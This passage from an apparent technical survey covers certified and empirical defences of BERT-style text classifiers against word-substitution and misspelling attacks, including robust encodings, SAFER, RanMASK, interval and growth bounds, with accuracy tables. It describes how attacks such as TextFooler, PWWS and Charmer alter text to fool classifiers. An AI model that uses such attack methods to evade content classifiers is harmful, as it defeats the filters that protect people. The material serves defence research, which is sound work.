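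A correction step can also protect a system by forcing the attacker to damage the text more. In an example from Li, Song and Qiu, TextFooler fooled BERT by changing a few words of a review, such as "have" to "possess" and "revolves" to "spins". Against mask-and-refill, the attack replaced much of the review, producing phrases like "oils can not last endless" and "my lived in the city", and the system still classified it as positive with a probability of about 0.8. If the attack had eventually succeeded, it would have counted against the defence as much as a successful two-word change, even though no spammer could have used the text.

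## Correction steps that come with a guarantee

Every accuracy reported so far for word substitution is only an upper limit on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no text in B(x) changes the class, and certified accuracy is the share of texts that the system classifies correctly with such a proof. For any system,

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The simplest way to prove that no allowed attack on a text can change the prediction is to run the classifier on every output the correction step could produce from the attacked text. This is feasible only if there are very few such outputs, and the robust encodings of Jones and colleagues are designed to keep the number small.

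### Testing every encoded sentence

The encoder picks the code for each word without using the words around it, so the number of encoded sentences an attacker can produce is the product of the numbers of possible codes for each word. If the five words of a sentence have 1, 1, 2, 1 and 3 possible codes, there are 1 × 1 × 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 encoded sentences. If the classifier gets all six right, no attack using allowed misspellings can succeed.

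The number of misspellings behind those few sentences can be enormous. Counting the correct spelling, one edit inside each word allows 78 versions of "the", 182 of "movie", 78 of "was" and 390 of "miserable", so "the movie was miserable" has

78 × 182 × 78 × 390 = 431,842,320

versions.

To build the encoder, Jones and colleagues sorted 100,000 common English words into groups. The code for a group is its most frequent word, which keeps BERT's pretraining on English useful. A misspelling that is not in the vocabulary gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from, and any other unknown string gets a placeholder. They then trained BERT on encoded text in the usual way.

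### Stability and fidelity

The hard part is choosing the groups. Like "aut" earlier, the typo "aet" could come from either "at" or "abet", and one of those words is unstable unless they share a code.

An encoding is stable if the typos of each word lead to few codes. Let ρ(w) be the frequency of word w, and B_π(w) the set of codes that w and its typos can receive. For a grouping C,

Stab(C) = − Σ ρ(w) |B_π(w)|.

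An encoding has high fidelity if it keeps apart the words that a classifier needs to tell apart. To measure this without choosing a task, the formula represents word i by a vector vᵢ with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, and each group by the frequency-weighted average μ of its members:

Fid(C) = − Σ ρ(wᵢ) ‖vᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²,

where c(i) is the group that contains word i. For a group of two words with frequencies a and b, the loss of fidelity works out as 2ab/(a + b). Suppose "at" has a frequency of 0.005, "about" 0.002 and "abet" 0.000001. Merging "at" with "abet" costs about 0.000002, while merging "at" with "about" costs about 0.003, more than 1,000 times as much.

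The first clustering method maximises stability. It links any two words that share a typo, then gives the same code to all words connected by a chain of links. The words "at" and "about" have no typo in common, but "abet" shares the typo "aet" with "at" and "abot" with "about", so all three get the same code.

The second method, agglomerative clustering, starts with every word in its own group. It repeatedly merges the two groups that most increase

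Φ(C) = γ Fid(C) + (1 − γ) Stab(C),

and stops when no merger increases it. Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.3. Merging "at" and "about" would make only the rare word "abet" more stable, so this method would probably leave them apart.

### What the guarantee costs

The table gives average accuracy over six tasks. Because the reachable sets are small, the last column is exact robust accuracy.

| Encoding, with BERT | No attack | Beam search | Every allowed misspelling |
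|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of shared typos | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Agglomerative clustering | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

BERT alone scores 86.2% on text that hasn't been attacked, ten points higher than with the better encoding. But the encoding guarantees 71.3% accuracy under attack, while the beam search alone reduced accuracy with the typo corrector of Pruthi and colleagues to 35.3%.

Whether the encoding is worthwhile depends on how many texts are attacked. The beam search reduced plain BERT's accuracy to 6.6%. Against an attacker this strong, the encoding adds 64.7 points of accuracy on attacked texts, but it loses 10.1 points on ordinary ones. If a share s of all texts is attacked, the encoded system is more accurate overall when 64.7s > 10.1(1 − s), or when s is above about 13.5%. For a service that sees fewer attacks, the encoding is worthwhile only if errors on attacked texts matter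 more than errors on ordinary ones.

Results also vary by task. On film reviews, accuracy without an attack fell from 93.8% to 83.1%, and 80.7% of the reviews were safe from every allowed misspelling. On the smallest task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, robust accuracy was 49.8%, no better than guessing.

With agglomerative clustering, 46% of the test texts had only one possible encoding, so no misspelling could affect them. Another 0.009% had more than 10,000 encodings, and Jones and colleagues counted those as successful attacks. They also found that an attacker who misspells four well-chosen words does as much damage as one who misspells every word.

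The guarantee reduces accuracy less when the attacker is more restricted. If the attacker can only reorder the inner letters of a word, the first letter, the last letter and the sorted inner letters identify each group completely. Accuracy is then 81.4% with or without an attack, while a beam-search attack lowers plain BERT's accuracy to 15.7%.

A corrector that used context could preserve more of the text. But its output for one word would depend on the typos in the other words, so a tester could no longer count the possible outputs word by word and might have to run all 431,842,320 misspellings.

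### Synonym encoding

*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to word substitution. Its encoder goes through the dictionary from the most frequent word to the least. For each word without a code, it finds the ten nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in a space of word vectors. It gives the word the code of the closest neighbour that already has one. If none does, the word itself becomes a new code. The encoder then gives the same code to any of those neighbours without one.

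The encoder did well against three substitution attacks that searched against the whole system. The table gives results with BERT, using whichever attack did the most damage to each system:

| Texts | No attack, BERT alone | No attack, encoded | Attacked, BERT alone | Attacked, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 92.3% | 89.5% | 24.5% | 89.3% |
| AG News | 94.6% | 94.1% | 58.5% | 88.5% |
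| Yahoo questions by topic | 77.7% | 76.2% | 15.7% | 66.4% |

These are still accuracies under attack, measured on samples of 200 texts. Wang and colleagues did not test every encoded version of a text. Testing them all might be possible for a short review, but if just 30 words in a long review have two possible codes each, there are 2³⁰ versions, or about a billion.

The results also depend on where the attacker finds synonyms. Wang and colleagues used the same word vectors to build the synonym lists for all the methods they tested. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) tested synonym encoding again with attacks that draw on other sources, including the dictionary WordNet. A recurrent network's accuracy on IMDB under the PWWS attack was 61.9%, compared with 76.1% in the original paper.

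### Why synonyms are harder to group

Two words can each be similar in meaning to a third without being similar to each other. In the chain "superb", "great", "good", "decent", "passable", "mediocre", "poor", each word is a plausible substitute for the one beside it, but the first and last are opposites. Grouping by chains would give all seven words the same code, so a classifier of film reviews could no longer use them to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

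Cutting the chain gives the words at its ends different codes but loses the guarantee. Wherever the cut falls, an attacker can change a word's code by replacing it with its neighbor across the cut, for example "decent" with "passable". Typos also form chains, but many of those run through rare words like "abet", where a cut does little harm. In this chain, every word is common and indicates something about the writer's opinion.

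How synonym encoding groups words depends on the order in which it visits them. If it starts at the two ends of a chain of synonyms, the words in the middle are split between two codes, but if it works from one end to the other, they can all share one code. Visiting frequent words first made the system much more robust than visiting words in random order. Raising the distance limit to 0.5 also helped, but higher limits reduced accuracy under attack because the groups took in words that were not synonyms.

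Wang and colleagues argue that imperfect groups do little harm. They replaced 10% of the words in news items with arbitrary words, and a classifier's accuracy fell by only 2.4%. But random replacements mostly hit words that have little effect on the predicted class, whereas a bad merger in a synonym encoder could affect the same decisive word in every text that contains it.

### Random substitution encoding

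Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, replace the fixed code with a random choice. For each text, their encoder picks a substitution rate, selects words at that rate and swaps each for a random synonym. It makes new choices each time it processes a text, both in training and in use.

On IMDB, this raised a recurrent network's accuracy under PWWS from 26.3% to 82.2%, and lowered its accuracy on unattacked text by less than two points. The attack queried the defended system, so the random answers may have misled its search, as they did with the random correction steps of 2022. One random draw doesn't guarantee the result of the next, so to get a guarantee from randomness, the system has to classify many copies of a text and count the results.

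### Interval bounds

Some certificates need no correction step because they bound the classifier's output directly. Jia and colleagues use interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest value each number inside the classifier can take.

Imagine a very simple classifier that gives each word a score, adds the scores and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. For the example review, suppose that the permitted substitutes give these ranges:

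| Word | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| triumph | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| relentless | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| beautiful | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| downbeat | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| darkness | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Ten numbers are enough to prove that the total must lie between 0.2 and 1.8, so the review stays positive in all 59,049 versions.

A real classifier represents each word by a vector. The method finds the smallest box that contains the vectors of all the permitted substitutes. It computes a range for every number in the next layer, then does the same for each later layer up to the output. The box also contains points that belong to no word. For example, if two substitutes are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the box includes (1, 1). The ranges are therefore wider than necessary, and they widen with each layer.

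Jia and colleagues trained their classifiers to keep the ranges narrow, using the usual training loss plus the worst loss the bounds allow. Accuracy on IMDB under a substitution attack was 75%, compared with 8% after normal training and 35% after training on randomly altered reviews. They also had to change the attacker's rules, because a certificate needs a list of allowed substitutions that is fixed in advance. An earlier attack had judged each substitution in the already altered text, so one change could permit or forbid another.

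Interval bounds work for small networks but not for BERT. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no result for them with BERT, because the bounds widen exponentially with the number of layers and become too loose to use.

### Counting votes over random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids this problem by treating the classifier as a black box. It makes many copies of a text, replaces every word in each copy with a random word from that word's pool, and takes a vote of the classifier's predictions. Let g(x, c) be the probability that the classifier assigns class c to a random copy of x.

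If an attacker replaces a word with a synonym, the system draws from the synonym's pool instead. The more the two pools overlap, the less the vote can change. Let qᵢ be the smallest overlap between the pool of word i and that of any permitted synonym, as a share of the pool. If the attacker may change every word, no class's probability can change by more than

q = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L.

The prediction cannot change if the winning class leads the runner-up by more than 2q. With five changeable words and an overlap of 0.95 for each, q is 0.23, so in a two-class task the winner needs more than 73% of the vote for this guarantee. With 20 such words, q is 0.64, and even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee.

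Ye and colleagues therefore need most overlaps to be exactly 1. They link synonyms into chains, as in the grouping by shared typos. When a chain has at most 100 words, the whole chain is the pool for every word in it, so substitutions within it have no effect on the vote. For longer chains, the pool is the 100 words closest in meaning. The table shows how the size limit affected a small classifier on IMDB:

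| Maximum pool size | No attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

The same trade-off between stability and fidelity applies here, because small pools overlap too little and large ones include words with other meanings. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* makes the same criticism, and reports that gaining some robustness lowered SAFER's accuracy on ordinary text from 96% to 82%.

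With BERT, SAFER certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews. On Amazon reviews, where Ye and colleagues report results only for a small classifier, it certified 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for interval bounds. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong because the system estimates g from a sample of copies, but the designer can set that chance.

### Hiding words at random

RanMASK (2021) needs no synonym list. It hides most of the words in each copy of the text and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions on the remaining words. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies the idea to search rankings, explains that if an attacker has changed only a few words, a masked copy is unlikely to contain all of them.

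Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, give the bound behind such methods. Suppose that each copy shows s of a text's n words and the attacker has changed d of them. The chance that a copy shows at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. In the worst case, every such copy changes its vote. For a 40-word news item with 90% of its words hidden, Δ is 0.19 for two changed words, 0.43 for five and 0.55 for seven. A class with more than 0.5 + Δ of the vote is safe, so this form of the bound can cover at most six changed words.

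Gietz and Kalita compared RanMASK with their own method, MaskPure, on AG News. With 90% of the words hidden, RanMASK was 91.1% accurate and the median text could withstand changes to five words. With 40% hidden, it was 96.2% accurate but the median fell to one word. MaskPure, which fills in the hidden words before classifying, reached a median of at most two. These medians are weaker than strict guarantees because Gietz and Kalita only approximate the factor by which Δ is multiplied to allow for copies whose vote does not change.

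Of the two voting methods, SAFER protects against an attacker who can change every word but only to listed synonyms, while RanMASK protects against one who can replace words with anything but can change only a few.

### Growth bounds

Two recent papers return to the inside of the classifier. Bouri and Saoud limit how steeply its outputs can rise or fall. Each entry Mᵢⱼ of their growth bound matrix is at least as large as the slope of output i with respect to input number j, anywhere in the allowed range. If a substitution changes input j by δⱼ, output i can change by at most

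Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|.

Training then penalises large entries in M. For a recurrent network, each pass through the IMDB data took 25 seconds, compared with nearly five minutes for interval bounds.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also limit the curvature, or how quickly the slopes change. With Tᵢⱼₖ as the limit on the second derivatives, their bound is

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|.

The S-GBT paper describes its bound as tighter certified robustness, but the bound is never tighter than the older one. M already limits the slope everywhere, so the first sum is a valid bound by itself, and adding the second sum, the curvature term, can only loosen it. With one input, M = 2, T = 3 and δ = 0.1, the older bound is 0.2 and the newer one is 0.215. The curvature term would help if the first sum used the actual slope at the original text. If that slope were 0.5, the bound would be 0.065. Any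 benefit of S-GBT as published must therefore come from training, which makes the classifier smoother.

Both papers also call some of their results certified when they are accuracies under attack. The first reports 84.3% on IMDB and the second 90.7% on Yahoo questions, in both cases under an attack called PSO, which searches for combinations of substitutions. The two figures also seem to count different texts. Bouri and colleagues count only texts that the classifier got right before the attack, while the 2025 paper describes a random sample of all texts. Multiplying the newer figures by accuracy without an attack makes them roughly comparable:

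| Texts and classifier | Growth bound matrix, under PSO | S-GBT, no attack | S-GBT under PSO, as reported | S-GBT under PSO, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 84.3% | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| IMDB, recurrent | 84.3% | 88.4% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Yahoo, convolutional | 67.3% | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| Yahoo, recurrent | 68.6% | 66.4% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

On this estimate, the newer method is less accurate under attack than the older one in all four cases.

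Bouri and Saoud also report 90.6% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler for a system in which BERT supplies the word vectors and the matrix covers only the layers after BERT. Changing one word can alter the vectors BERT produces for all the others, so a list of permitted synonyms does not directly limit δ. The result is therefore evidence of robustness to TextFooler, but it does not prove robustness to every substitution on the list.

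### When a certificate covers the combined system

A certificate for f applies to the text that f receives, which may differ from what the attacker sent. Let C(z) be the set of texts that f provably puts in the same class as z. The certificate covers the combined system if

t(B(x)) ⊆ C(t(x)).

If every output that t can produce from B(x) lies in the set certified around t(x), then F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in B(x).

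A corrector that changes only misspelled words meets the condition if the original and all its permitted substitutions are correctly spelled. A certificate for f on B(x) is then also a certificate for F.

The neutral-word corrector of Pruthi and colleagues can break the condition because it replaces a rare synonym with "a", which is not on any synonym list. The designer could add "a" to every list before certifying f. Ye and colleagues suggest a similar step for attacks that use unlisted words: adding an unknown-word marker to every synonym set. Each addition enlarges the set the proof must cover, so fewer texts will qualify for the guarantee.

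In CluCERT, a language model first reduces the text to a fixed number of important words, and Wang and colleagues compute the certificate for this shortened text. Suppose the certificate tolerates two changed words. If an attacker changes one word of the original text, the model may drop the first word it had kept and add a different one at the end. Every remaining word then moves up one place, so the new shortened text can differ from the old one in every position. The certificate does not cover this change to the original unless the selection is shown to be stable.

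Translators and paraphrasers are even harder to certify, because nobody can list every output they might produce for every text in B(x). Their output may also have a different number of words from the input, which a certificate for substitutions does not cover.

SAFER can avoid this problem because its proof uses only the outputs of the system it queries. A designer can make the random copies from the attacker's text and send each one through both t and f. The certificate then covers a vote over the whole system, whatever t does. This takes more time because the corrector has to process every copy. At 7 milliseconds per sentence, the BERT corrector of Jayanthi and colleagues would take 7 seconds for 1,000 copies of a one-sentence text. BERT-Defense, at 8 seconds per sentence, would take more than two hours.

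### The list behind the guarantee

The main objection to certificates is that they hold only for the changes they assume. For example, Charmer, a later misspelling attack, beat the robust encodings almost every time once it could use characters other than lowercase English letters. Bouri and Saoud call it unrealistic to assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms.

SAFER seems to have the same weakness. Its paper certifies 87.35% of IMDB reviews, but Bouri and Saoud list its accuracy under TextFooler as 9.5%, slightly below the 10.3% for undefended BERT. An attack limited to SAFER's synonyms could not succeed on a certified review, apart from the small statistical risk. So TextFooler must have used other words, unless the system in the second test differed from the certified one, for example by using fewer random copies.

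Defenders of certificates can reply that every test of robustness assumes some list of allowed changes. An experiment with TextFooler covers only the neighbours TextFooler considers and the small share of combinations its search tries. A certificate covers every combination on its list, so no future search over the same list can bring the robust encodings below 71.3%. By contrast, successive attacks on the typo corrector lowered its accuracy on film reviews from 75% to zero. Some of that fall came from looser rules and some from better searches, and a certificate would have ruled out the part due to better searches. A certificate also states its list explicitly, so others can check it and propose additions.

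However, adding words to the list is not always an improvement, because a certified classifier must then ignore more real differences in meaning. In one attack that Bouri and Saoud show, the word describing a film's direction changes from "masterful" to "proficient", which is much fainter praise. If the list permits that change, the classifier has to ignore the difference.
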